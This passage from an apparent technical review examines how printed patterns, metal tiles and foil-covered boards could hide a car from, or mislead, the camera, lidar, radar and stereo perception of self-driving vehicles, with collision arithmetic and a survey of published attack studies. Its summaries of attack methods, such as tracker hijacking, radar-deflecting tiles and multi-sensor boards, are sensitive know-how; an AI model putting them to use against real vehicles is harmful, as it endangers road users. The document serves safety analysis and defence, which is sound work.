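Another limitation is that Wang and colleagues recorded what the car displayed to its driver. Displaying the sign is most of what a traffic-sign recognition function does, but other parts of a driving system may react to a car in the lane without displaying anything. A blank display would therefore not prove that the system had failed to detect the car.

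None of the vehicle studies in the table tested a full-size patterned car against a production vehicle. Zhu and colleagues used real cars with a research detector, and Swearingen tested a full-size wrapped Toyota with a surveillance camera. There is therefore only indirect evidence that a printed pattern can hide a real car from a detector that the pattern's designer did not build. The two successes on stop signs make it plausible for some production systems, but the 28 failures make it unlikely that one pattern would work on most of them. A direct test would need little more than Wang and colleagues already had. Their rooftop trials took a little over two hours per vehicle, and a parked, wrapped car could replace the sign.

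## Whether missed detections lead to a collision

Whether a self-driving car hits a hidden car depends on when during the approach its detector misses the car, and on whether the driver or emergency braking intervenes. A pattern may easily prevent a tracker from confirming a new car but take minutes to remove one it has already confirmed.

### One approach at 100 km/h

Suppose a patterned car has stopped in a motorway lane and a self-driving vehicle approaches it at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s). The vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², and its brakes take effect 0.5 s after the software decides to stop. Its camera takes 20 frames a second, the detector can find a car from 120 m, and the tracker confirms an object after four consecutive detections.

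Braking from that speed takes $v^2/(2a)$ = 64 m, and the vehicle covers another 14 m during the delay. The tracker therefore has to confirm the car by the time it is 78 m away. The vehicle covers the distance from 120 m to 78 m in 1.5 s, which gives the detector about 30 frames.

The simplest calculation treats the frames as independent, each with the same chance *p* of a detection. If *f*(*n*) is the chance that *n* frames contain no run of four detections, then

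$$f(n) = f(n-1) - (1-p)\,p^4 f(n-5)$$

with *f* equal to 1 for fewer than four frames and $f(4) = 1-p^4$. The subtracted term is the chance that frame *n* completes the first such run. This takes four detections, a miss just before them, and no run in the *n* − 5 frames before that miss.

The chance of confirmation in time is 1 − *f*(30), which is 64% at a miss rate of 50%, 0.24% at a miss rate of 90%, and about 1 in 3.7 million at a miss rate of 99%. So a pattern that hides the car in only half the frames delays confirmation too long in 36% of approaches. Requiring consecutive detections accounts for much of the delay. If the tracker accepted any four detections among the 30 frames, the chance at a 90% miss rate would be 35%, though the vehicle would also brake more often for objects that aren't there.

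If the tracker confirms the car late, at 60 m, the vehicle hits it at about 53 km/h instead of 100.

Speed greatly affects the result. At 50 km/h the vehicle can confirm the car as late as 23 m away and still stop. That leaves about 140 frames, and at a 50% miss rate the tracker confirms the car in time in more than 99% of approaches. A vehicle that brakes at only 3.4 m/s² needs 127 m to stop from 100 km/h, so it could not stop for a car first detected at 120 m, whether or not the car carried a pattern.

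### Misses that come in runs

In practice, detection results in consecutive frames are correlated. At 100 km/h the vehicle moves only 1.4 m between frames, so the car looks almost the same in consecutive frames, and a detector that finds it in one will probably find it in the next. Conditions such as low sun or an awkward viewing angle can also last for a whole approach. The table gives the chance of timely confirmation in the same example under three assumptions. In the middle column, a detection in one frame is followed by another in the next 80% of the time, so detections come in bursts of five frames on average. In the last column, the pattern either hides the car in every frame of an approach or fails in every frame.

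| Miss rate | Independent frames | Detections in bursts | All or nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 64% | 92% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24% | 29% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.00003% | 3% | 1% |

At a 99% miss rate, the vehicle practically never confirms the stopped car in time if misses are independent, but does so in one to three approaches out of a hundred if they come in bursts or are all-or-nothing. That is still dangerous for the people in the stopped car. At a 50% miss rate, the all-or-nothing figure is lower than the independent one, so assuming independence can either understate or overstate the chance of confirming the car in time. A study therefore needs to record the order of the detections along the approach.

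The arithmetic is very different for a car that the tracker has already confirmed, such as one that the vehicle has been following for a while. The pattern then has to cause *R* misses in a row. With independent frames and a miss rate *q*, the average wait for such a run is

$$\frac{1-q^R}{(1-q)\,q^R}\ \text{frames}$$

At a 90% miss rate and 20 frames a second, a tracker that drops a car after *R* consecutive misses takes an average of 0.4 s to do so for *R* = 6, the value in Baidu's Apollo software. The average rises to 33 s for *R* = 40 and more than four and a half minutes for *R* = 60. A high *R* therefore makes it hard for an attack to remove a car that the tracker has already confirmed, but it doesn't help with a car that the tracker has never confirmed.

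A tracker that remembers undetected cars for longer can also misplace them. Without new detections, a Kalman filter that assumes constant velocity keeps moving the car's estimated position at its last known speed. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² while the pattern hides it, after 3 s it is 27 m closer than its estimated position.

### Simulated drives at stop signs

Wang and colleagues' simulated drives provide the best measurements of this effect. They printed full-size stop signs and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, between 45 m and 4 m away. They split this range into nine bands and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign in each band, using at least 400 frames per rate. Then they ran a simulated vehicle towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times for each combination. The simulator supplied perfect detections, and the software deleted some at random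 to match the detection rate measured at that distance. A tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers used the remaining detections to drive the vehicle.

The five attacks tested had average success rates between 5% and 71%, and none caused a violation. The 71%, an average over the nine bands, was for YOLO v2, which never detected even a clean sign beyond 20 m. Averaged the same way, YOLO v2 missed the clean sign 66% of the time, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. Another attack, on YOLOv3, left the sign detectable in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m, just before a vehicle at 30 mph has to brake.

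Wang and colleagues redesigned their attacks to exclude distances at which the vehicle could no longer stop or the detector would miss the sign even without an attack. They also gave more weight to small images of the sign, because the sign appears small in far more frames than it appears large when a vehicle approaches at constant speed. Within the remaining distances, the attacks' success rates rose from 27–34% to 57–85%. The violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average, excluding speeds at which the vehicle also ran unaltered signs.

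The increase depended heavily on speed. With the redesigned stickers against YOLOv5, the vehicle ran the sign in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. The 10% result required an extra adjustment to the design. These stickers worked well at long range but poorly close up, and a faster vehicle has to decide whether to stop when it is further from the sign.

The finding that the original attacks were harmless also depends on hard braking. When the vehicle braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6.0, the original attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. The redesigned attack caused violations in an average of about 98% of runs across six combinations of tracker and braking. It reached 100% even when the tracker kept a lost object for 40 frames and the vehicle braked hard, probably because the tracker seldom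 confirmed the sign in the first place.

Wang and colleagues also simulated pedestrians in patterned T-shirts, which is closer to hiding a car because the hidden object is in the vehicle's path. The redesigned shirts led to collisions in 82% of runs on average. The original shirt, designed without considering braking distance, still led to collisions in 47%, so an attack can be dangerous without the redesign. However, they give no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so some of the collisions in that 47% may have had nothing to do with the pattern.

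The study hid no cars, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to them. Its detectors date from 2015 to 2020, the stickers' designers had full access to them, and all the driving was simulated. The simulator also deleted detections independently within each distance band, so it left out the bursts described above. A rough comparison of sizes suggests that the danger could extend to motorway speeds. A car 1.8 m wide at 78 m is about as wide in the image as a 75 cm stop sign at 32 m. In the distance band around 32 m, YOLOv5 detected the clean sign in 52% of frames and the sign with the original stickers in 4%. But a car has more for a detector to recognise than a sign, and a carmaker's own detector may well detect both from further away.

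Persistence also matters in the opposite kind of attack, which makes a vehicle detect something that isn't there. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a pattern on pedestrians' shirts to make a simulated vehicle see a stop sign. One pedestrian never stopped the vehicle in ten runs, nor did two who stood still and carried half the pattern each. Two who walked along with the vehicle, and so stayed in view, stopped it in up to half the runs. A pattern on the back of a car that the vehicle is following stays in view without any extra effort, because the distance between them hardly changes.

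### Moving a car instead of hiding it

A pattern can also attack the tracker directly. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* introduced one such attack, tracker hijacking. The pattern removes the detector's box around the car and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the same car and calculates that the car is moving sideways. When the detector finds the real car again, the car's box may be too far from the predicted position to match. The tracker then does not track the real car until the detector has found it in *H* new frames, while the false track continues for up to *R* frames.

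This attack needs to fool the detector for far fewer frames than hiding the car does. On 20 video clips, it took two to three consecutive frames on average, and nearly always succeeded with three. Erasing the box for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. The result held for several values of *H* and *R*, because the attack exploits how the tracker estimates motion and doesn't require the tracker to drop the car.

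The consequences are probably less severe than one would expect from the success rate. With the recommended settings at 30 frames a second, a car pushed out of the lane in this way is missing for 0.2 s, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels less than 6 m. The attack would have to be repeated, or happen at the last moment, to cause a crash. A parked car that appears to pull into the lane is a bigger problem, because its false track can last 2 s and may trigger an emergency stop with traffic behind. The experiment altered recorded frames digitally and did not simulate driving, so neither outcome was observed.

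Later work applied the attack to physical objects. *ControlLoc* (2024), which describes the original attack as having limited effectiveness even on digital images, reports an average success rate of 77.5% in tests with real vehicles. In simulators, its attack caused collisions or needless emergency stops, counted together, at an average rate of 81.3%. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage that shifts a car's estimated position a little further in each of three successive frames, so that the car seems to cut in and the vehicle behind brakes. A pattern can therefore be dangerous even if the detector reports an object in every frame, and a test that counts only missed detections would not reveal the danger.

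### Emergency braking and the driver

If the tracker fails, emergency braking or a supervising driver may still prevent the crash. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested both in simulation with OpenPilot. Owners can add this driver-assistance software from Comma.ai to their cars, and it has more than 10,000 users.

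The simulated vehicle cruised at 50 mph and caught up with slower traffic in six scenarios. In four of them, the car ahead held 30 mph, sped up from 30 to 40 mph, slowed from 40 to 30 mph, or braked from 30 mph to a stop. In the other two, another vehicle cut in, or the nearer of two cars ahead changed lanes. Each set of protections went through 120 runs, ten for each scenario at each of two starting distances.

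Chen and colleagues made the software overestimate the distance to the car ahead, rather than using printed patterns. The overestimate was 10 m once the car was within 80 m, 15 m within 25 m and 38 m within 20 m. They took these errors from *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which the attacker alters the live camera images, for example through malware in the vehicle. This requires far more access than applying a sticker. Zhou and colleagues chose to attack distance because, they argue, lowering the detection probability doesn't necessarily make cruise control behave dangerously.

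| Protection | Runs with an accident |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Emergency braking fed by the attacked camera | 81% |
| Driver reacting after 2.5 s | 60% |
| Driver and limits on acceleration and braking commands | 55% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking fed by the attacked camera | 49% |
| Emergency braking fed by an independent sensor | 0% |

Accidents here include leaving the lane as well as hitting the car ahead. The 60% for the driver alone follows from Chen and colleagues' statement that the driver prevented 40% of accidents. The accident rates they print for this case add up to only 52%, but one of them, 51.17%, is not a whole number of runs out of 120. It is probably a misprint for 59.17%, which would bring the total to 60%. Even without an attack, OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs. Ten of those crashes happened when the car ahead braked to a stop, the scenario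 closest to a stopped car in the lane, so the software already handled that scenario badly.

Emergency braking helped so little on the attacked camera because it divides the estimated distance to the car ahead by the closing speed and brakes when the resulting time is too short. For a vehicle at 50 mph behind a car at 30 mph, braking starts at 5.9 s and reaches full force at 2.3 s. When the car ahead is 19 m away, the true time is 2.1 s, which calls for full braking. The 38 m error makes the software calculate 6.4 s instead, so it doesn't brake at all. A hidden car would be worse in this respect, because the software can't calculate a time for a car it hasn't detected.

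The 0% for an independent sensor is the result with correct data, because Chen and colleagues assumed that the attack did not affect this sensor. It therefore cannot show whether a real radar would report the car and the vehicle would act on that report. Some vehicles also switch off their own emergency braking when driver assistance is active, which would leave them in the first row of the table or, with an attentive driver, the third.

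The result for the driver is harder to interpret because the simulated driver brakes only in response to certain cues, such as a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, a vehicle cutting in, or a gap shorter than a car's length. It brakes 2.5 s after the cue and never notices a car ahead without one. When emergency braking had an independent sensor, and so presumably correct warnings, the driver braked in 93% of runs, compared with 66% for the driver alone. Faster reactions helped only moderately. The driver prevented 53% to 55% of accidents with reaction times of 1 to 2 s, and 40% to 43% with reaction times of 2.5 to 3.5 s.

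A real driver who watches the road would see the car and do better. But driver assistance encourages people to wait and see whether the vehicle will brake by itself, and in the example at 100 km/h that is too late. A driver who needs 2.5 s to react has to notice the stopped car from about 134 m away, which is farther than the detector would find even an unpatterned car. If the driver realises only at 78 m that the vehicle isn't braking, the brakes come on about 9 m from the car. Even with a reaction time of 1 s, the vehicle still hits the car at about 46 km/h. When they work, most systems brake earlier and more gently than this, so a driver who knows the vehicle well may notice sooner that something is wrong.

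In some OpenPilot runs, the camera software stopped detecting the car ahead entirely once it was within about 2 m, and the vehicle accelerated into it. Cruise control may react to any hidden car this way, because it returns to the driver's set speed when it detects nothing ahead. The sudden acceleration would alert the driver, but probably too late to help at that distance.

### Driving models without a list of objects

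Many newer driving models are end-to-end, meaning that one network goes from camera images to a planned path without keeping a list of objects. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the network combines the images with the route and the vehicle's speed in a shared internal representation, then uses this to predict a series of points for the vehicle to drive through. No step has to detect cars, so there may be no miss rate to measure, and an adversarial pattern matters if it changes the planned path.

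In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) tested this with four research planners. Each planner uses a network to score a fixed set of candidate paths and follows the highest-scoring one. None separately checks that the chosen path is free of obstacles. The researchers computed one pattern per planner and digitally pasted it onto other vehicles in recorded street scenes, scaled to half the size of the box around the vehicle. They designed the pattern to raise the scores of dangerous paths, whether or not the network still registered the vehicle.

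| Planner | Collision rate, no pattern | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |

The random patterns had almost no effect, so the increases come from the computed designs. The size of the increase differs widely between planners. GTRS-DP hardly got worse, but it was already the worst of the four. GTRS-Dense, which scores each path separately for several kinds of danger, kept its collision rate below 3%. But that rate rose to 26% when Bouzidi and colleagues altered the camera image itself instead of pasting a pattern onto a vehicle, so separate scores do not protect against every attack.

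These collision rates may overstate the danger on the road. The benchmark checks each planned path as if the vehicle followed it for several seconds without updating it. A real vehicle makes a new plan many times a second, so a bad plan, like a missed frame, may last only until the next one. The attack also needed full access to each planner and was not tested with printed patterns.

The alternative is closed-loop testing, in which the model's output moves the vehicle and so determines what the camera sees next. According to *AD$^2$* (2026), researchers have done very little of this for attacks on end-to-end models. *ReasonBreak* (2026) ran closed-loop tests on models that produce written reasoning along with a path, and found about three to four additional collisions, depending on which part of the model the attack targeted. One of the models often left the road even without an attack. An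 attack on such an unstable system can replace one failure with another, so a small change in the number of collisions is hard to interpret.

The evidence is stronger that a pattern on the car ahead can influence an end-to-end model for a long time. Sun and colleagues mounted a screen on the back of a simulated car driving in front of the victim, and led the victim to a destination of their choice on 34 of 39 routes. But the screen changed its pattern whenever the victim drifted from the intended path, which a sticker cannot do. Neither they nor Bouzidi and colleagues let an end-to-end model drive all the way up to a stopped car with a fixed pattern, which is the case that matters most for a patterned car in a motorway lane.

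## Whether lidar, radar and other checks would still see the car

A patterned car stopped in a motorway lane still reflects laser pulses and radio waves, and Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that stickers barely affect lidar. A vehicle with lidar or radar may still hit the car if its software discards their measurements or gives the camera's output priority.

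### What ink leaves unchanged

A lidar pulse takes about half a microsecond to reach a car 78 m away and return, whatever the car's colour. In the earlier example at 100 km/h, the vehicle had to confirm the stopped car by that distance. Colour affects only how much of the light comes back. Automotive lidar uses infrared light, and a surface that absorbs it or reflects it away from the sensor gives fewer usable returns, so a wrap might reduce the number of lidar points on the car at long range. Ordinary black paint can do the same, and patterns computed to fool a camera are not designed for this effect.

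Ink probably affects radar even less. Radar waves pass through thin paper and fabric, and presumably through a vinyl wrap, then bounce off the metal underneath. The aluminium stickers that hid cars from thermal cameras are metal, but they should change the echo very little when they lie flat on a metal body.

If the lidar or radar works and the software acts on its data, the self-driving car still has evidence that something large is in the lane. The pattern hides only what a camera alone can provide, such as the object's class label and whether its brake lights are on.

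Lidar provides less evidence of a car at long range. If its beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high returns about 280 points at 20 m but only about 20 at 78 m, from which the software must determine whether the object is a car.

### Lidar and radar software can miss cars too

Most driving systems make that decision with another neural network, trained on lidar scans of ordinary cars. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, attacked four such networks with an object on the car's roof. They started with a sphere and used software to adjust its shape until the network's score for the whole car fell. The object could extend up to 0.7 m from its centre horizontally and 0.5 m vertically, so it was closer in size to a piece of luggage than to a sticker. They added it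 digitally to recorded scans of 6,544 cars and did not build a physical version.

The attack worked best against a version of the detector PIXOR, which missed 80.9% of the cars it had found before. PointPillar missed 57.5% and PointRCNN 32.3%. PointRCNN missed almost no cars near the sensor, probably because it treats every point as a possible car and a nearby car has very many points. An object computed against the standard PIXOR hid cars from PointPillar only 8.2% of the time, while one computed against PointPillar hid them from PIXOR 54.9% of the time.

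These rates overstate how often the car would go undetected. Tu and colleagues counted a car as detected only if the overlap between the network's box and the true box was more than 70% of their combined area. A box that is a metre too short can fail this test, but a self-driving vehicle would still brake for the car.

Ordinary objects on a car's roof can hide it from lidar without anyone intending it. An unmodified couch hid cars from PIXOR in 23.3% of cases and an unmodified canoe in 26.9%. Changing their shapes by at most 3 cm raised those rates to 68.6% and 59.5%. Training helps, however. After Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with random objects on car roofs, a new attack computed against the retrained detector succeeded in 14.4% of cases, down from 77.3% before retraining, with no loss of accuracy on normal traffic.

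Radar has long had trouble with stopped cars. It can pick out a moving car by its closing speed, but a stopped car closes at the vehicle's own speed, like everything fixed to the ground. Conventional car radar also measures height poorly or not at all, which makes it hard to distinguish a car under a bridge from the bridge. A developer may therefore want the camera to confirm a stationary object. Newer radars that also measure elevation, described in the review *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), should reduce the need for this confirmation.

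Radar software also estimates the background noise and discards echoes that don't rise far enough above it, because trees and lamp posts would otherwise cause constant false alarms. Some newer systems then pass the radar data through a neural network, which can be fooled like any other.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *TileMask*, did this with two small objects on the back of a Honda saloon. (They are not the group behind the thermal stickers.) Each object carried metal tiles tilted at computed angles, so that each tile reflected a chosen amount of the radar signal back to the sensor. The objects had a combined area of 0.06 m², about one sheet of A4, and the researchers disguised them as a pizza advertisement. In 40 drives towards the car, the network detected it in 7% of 2,316 frames, compared with 95% without the objects.

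The tests started only 20 m from the car, so they don't cover motorway braking distances. How well the objects worked also depended on the shape of the car. In simulation they hid other saloons in 85% to 89% of frames but an SUV in only 38%. Two metal boards stuck on at random angles hid the car in 7%, so an ordinary metal sign is unlikely to hide a car by accident.

### When the sensors disagree

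If the camera misses the patterned car but the lidar detects it, the simplest designs resolve the disagreement with a fixed rule applied to each sensor's finished list of objects. Cao and colleagues found such rules in the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware.AI, and note that developers can inspect these rules and add safety requirements by hand.

Choosing a rule means trading missed cars against false braking. The table shows this trade-off for made-up but plausible numbers, assuming that all errors are independent. Each time the vehicle approaches a car, the camera has a 90% chance of failing to confirm it in time if it is patterned and a 2% chance if it is ordinary. The chance of failure is 1% for the lidar and 10% for the radar. On a given stretch of empty road, the chance of reporting a phantom obstacle is 1% for the camera, 0.5% for the lidar and 2% for the radar.

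| Rule for braking | Patterned car missed | Ordinary car missed | Phantom obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera or lidar suffices | 0.9% | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| Camera and lidar must agree | 90.1% | 3.0% | 0.005% |
| Two of camera, lidar and radar | 9.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

If camera and lidar must agree, adding lidar makes the vehicle slightly more likely to miss a patterned car. If either sensor is enough, the vehicle nearly always stops for the patterned car, but it brakes for objects that aren't there 300 times as often as when both must agree. Requiring two of the three sensors to agree looks like a good compromise for ordinary cars, but the camera usually misses a patterned car, so lidar and radar must both detect it.

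Averaging has a similar effect. If the camera software gives the car a score of 0.1 and the lidar software gives it 0.8, the average is 0.45, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 rejects the detection. A developer can partly resolve the dilemma by having the vehicle slow gently when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard only when a second agrees. This gives the other sensors more time, but it also causes some unexplained slowing.

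Many recent systems merge camera and lidar data early, so they have no explicit rule for how much weight to give each sensor. The network learns this from examples. Ordinary traffic data does little to train it to rely on the lidar when the camera image is misleading, because the two sensors nearly always agree in that data.

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested six camera-lidar networks and one camera-only network on recorded street scenes. They attached a computed patch to a target object in the camera images and left the lidar data unchanged. The attack worked on all seven networks, and the average detection score for the target fell from 0.728 to 0.156. On two of the networks, a patch on the road or another part of the background could also hide objects nearby.

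This is the most important fusion result for printed patterns because the attack needs only a sticker. However, the attack requires full access to the network, and a score of 0.156 hides the car only if the detection threshold is higher. The result also applies to networks that merge sensor data early. A vehicle that also runs a separate lidar detector would still have that detector's result.

How much a network depends on its camera varies enormously. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, from the group behind TileMask, attacked one sensor at a time and recorded how far the final confidence moved. They then scaled the effects so that they add up to 1 for each method:

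| Fusion method | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted Box Fusion (combines finished detections) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion (merges features) | 0.81 | 0.19 | – |
| CRFNet (merges features) | – | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| RadarNet (merges features) | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| LFusion (merges features) | – | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN (one sensor guides the other) | – | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet (one sensor guides the others) | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

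HD-FPNet uses all three sensors, but nearly three quarters of the effect came through the camera, so the number of sensors on a vehicle doesn't show how much it depends on any one of them. RRPN uses radar to choose which parts of the image to examine, so its result depends almost entirely on the radar, which ink doesn't affect. These figures are shares of the total effect and don't show whether a given attack would succeed. Even BEVFusion's share of 0.19 could be enough to make it miss a car.

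### Hiding from every sensor at once

If a car accepts a detection from any one sensor, an attacker has to fool all of them at once. Cao and colleagues fooled camera and lidar together by changing an object's shape, which both sensors measure. They computed small deformations that made objects such as a traffic cone look worn or damaged and kept both detectors from reporting them. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of trials across three object types and the fusion software of Apollo and Autoware.AI. A lidar on a real vehicle missed a 3D-printed altered object in 107 of 108 frames. In simulation, a vehicle running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none.

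The method hides only the object itself. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports a similar lidar result, with a printed object that Apollo's software missed in all 36 frames. But the software also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 frames, and small objects are hard for lidar to detect anyway. A car is far larger, and nobody can reshape its body by computer, so these results are weak evidence of how easily a car could be hidden from lidar.

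The 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues comes much closer to hiding a car. They put a colour pattern and metal foil on flat boards. The pattern fools the camera, the tilted foil deflects radar waves away from the receiver, and the boards add or block lidar points in places that disrupt the lidar's neural network. In one test, drones held two boards near a parked car. In another, the researchers mounted both boards on the car, one disguised as an advertising poster and the other as part of a roof sign. As their test vehicle approached from 30 m to 5 m away, the detection rate fell from 92% to 6% for the lidar software, from 100% to 1% for the camera and from 100% to zero for the radar.

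With results like these, no rule for combining the sensors' outputs can detect the car, because almost none of those outputs are correct. However, the attack is demanding, since the researchers knew the detection software and computed the boards for a chosen stretch of road. They also began at 30 m, which is far enough to matter in a town but much shorter than the stopping distance from motorway speed. In a comparison on recorded scenes, an earlier type of roof object that targets camera and lidar hid no cars when a radar detection alone was enough for a car to count as detected.

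| Attack | What it requires | Sensors it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | A printed patch | Camera, and through it the merged result |
| Tu and colleagues | A bulky object on the roof | Lidar |
| TileMask | Two tiled metal objects, disguised as signs | Radar |
| Cao and colleagues | A specially shaped object, which hides only itself | Camera and lidar |
| Zhu and colleagues (2024) | Foil-covered boards on the car or on drones | Camera, lidar and radar |
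| Radar spoofing | A transmitter aimed at the victim | Radar |

Only the patch is a sticker in the ordinary sense. The spoofing devices that the TileMask study reviewed cost $540 and $1,920, and needed either a fixed distance from the victim's car or a cable connected to its radar. Nobody will drive around with such equipment by accident, but people might buy a patterned wrap for privacy or because they like it.

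### Checks that need no recognition

A vehicle doesn't need to know that something is a car in order to stop for it. An occupancy grid divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and estimates for each whether anything solid is in it. A lidar return from a cell raises the estimate, and a pulse that passes through the cell lowers it. In the usual form, each measurement multiplies the odds that the cell is occupied:

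$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here *q* is the probability that the cell is occupied, based on the single measurement alone. If a cell starts at 50% and each return has *q* = 0.7, three returns raise it to 93%. The cells along the road that stay empty make up the free space, and the planner can keep the car within it.

An occupancy grid is a strong check against most of the lidar attacks above. The roof object of Tu and colleagues makes a network miss the car, but the lidar still records points from the car's body, as well as points from the object. A grid would mark those cells as occupied even when the network misses the car. It would also mark exhaust clouds, spray and drifting plastic bags, so developers filter it, and a strict filter can remove a distant car with 20 points. This defence works best with lidar, because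 foil that deflects radar waves leaves no echo for a radar grid to record.

A camera-only vehicle can estimate occupancy too, but it has to infer distance from images, usually with another neural network. The patterned-car studies in the earlier sections measured detection boxes around cars, so they don't show whether the same patterns would make such a network mark occupied space as empty. A pattern designed to lower a detector's score for "car" would not obviously have that effect, but the two networks may share the early layers that process the image, in which case the pattern could disrupt both.

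Stereo vision relies on geometry instead. Two cameras side by side record the same point at slightly different positions, and the difference, called the disparity, gives the distance:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

*f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the spacing between the cameras and *d* is the disparity. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes 0.3 m as a common camera spacing in real driving systems. With that spacing and *f* = 2,000, a car 20 m away has a disparity of 30 pixels. At 78 m the disparity is less than 8 pixels, and an error of one pixel shifts the distance estimate by more than 10 m.

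To find the disparity, the software must match each point in the left image with the same point in the right. On a surface with regular stripes, several matches look equally good. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, the car at 20 m, whose correct disparity is 30 pixels, could also match at 20 or 40 pixels, which would put it at 30 or 15 m.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reported that this weakness affects a wide range of stereo systems. A team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and found it in all of them. A pattern could make an obstacle seem much closer or farther away, and ordinary objects such as a striped fence can cause the same error. In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like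 pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking.

That test demonstrated a false alarm, so it is not evidence that stripes can hide a car. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because a vehicle that judges a stopped car to be 30 m away when it is 20 m away brakes too late. The announcement gives no success rates for either error. Simple stripes don't fool every system. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a plain repeated pattern was 7 m from the cameras, and its estimated distance was 7.1 m.

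Computed patterns can do more. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) designed a texture for a car's whole surface that makes each part of the car appear to be at the depth of its surroundings. The lower part matches the nearby road and the upper part matches the more distant background, so software that detects free space receives depths close to those of an empty road. The texture worked much better than two earlier patches against all five stereo networks they tested, and they report that a full driving system missed obstacles when they tested the texture on it. The texture is a printed wrap, so it counts as a sticker attack, although it too relied on access to the networks.

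These findings mean that stereo depth in a camera-only design isn't fully independent of what someone prints on a car. It may still detect most existing patterned cars, because stereo matching has trouble with plain paint and a busy, irregular pattern gives it more to match. A wrap designed to fool both a detector and a stereo system would probably be less effective against each. The Florida team has also developed countermeasures, including a change to conventional algorithms that recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from picking the wrong match.

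Motion provides another cue. As a vehicle approaches an object, the object's image grows, and dividing the image's size by its growth rate gives the time to impact without identifying the object or measuring its distance. For the car at 78 m, approached at 100 km/h, this is 2.8 s. The signal is weak at that range because the car's image, in the camera described above, is 46 pixels wide and grows by less than one pixel per frame. Measuring the growth also requires matching points between successive images, so repeated patterns can cause errors much as they can in stereo. And the image of a car that the vehicle is following at a steady distance doesn't grow.

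### One cause, two failures

Lidar can catch a car that the camera misses, but a pattern that fools only the camera still raises the risk of a collision. If the camera fails to confirm a patterned car in 90% of approaches and the lidar in 1%, and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of approaches. With an ordinary car that the camera misses in 2% of approaches, both fail in only 0.02%. The pattern therefore makes a collision from a failure of both sensors 45 times as likely, even though it doesn't affect the lidar.

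Independence is also a generous assumption. Let *c* and *l* be the failure probabilities of camera and lidar, and let β be the share of camera failures in which the same cause also defeats the lidar. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = c\,\big[\beta + (1-\beta)\,l\,\big]$$

With β = 5%, the result is 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 5.4%, six times the independent figure. Cutting the lidar's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the total only to 4.6%, whereas cutting β from 5% to 1% lowers it to 1.8%. A maker who wants to protect against hidden cars should therefore look for shared causes of failure before buying a better sensor.

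Several of the problems already discussed could make sensors fail together. A network that merges camera and lidar data can pass the camera's error on to the lidar's result. If a stationary radar echo counts only when the camera confirms it, radar misses every stopped car that the camera misses, so β is 1 for stopped cars. Heavy rain degrades both cameras and lidar. Adding more cameras that run the same detector protects against a dirty lens, but a pattern that fools one camera will probably fool the others.

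β also depends on who put the pattern on the car. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the related point that extra sensors help against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows which sensor to target. For a driver with a privacy wrap, β may be close to zero in a well-designed vehicle. For someone who mounts the foil-covered boards, it is close to 1 and the calculation for independent sensors is worthless.

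### The dispute over camera-only vehicles

Tesla began leaving radar out of new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras for its driver assistance. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that driving becomes less safe when radar or lidar contradicts the cameras, because the software has to choose which to use. Cost is another reason for using cameras, and Khan and colleagues say it is the main reason they are popular in automated vehicles generally. Supporters of this approach also point out that people drive by sight and that roads are built for human drivers.

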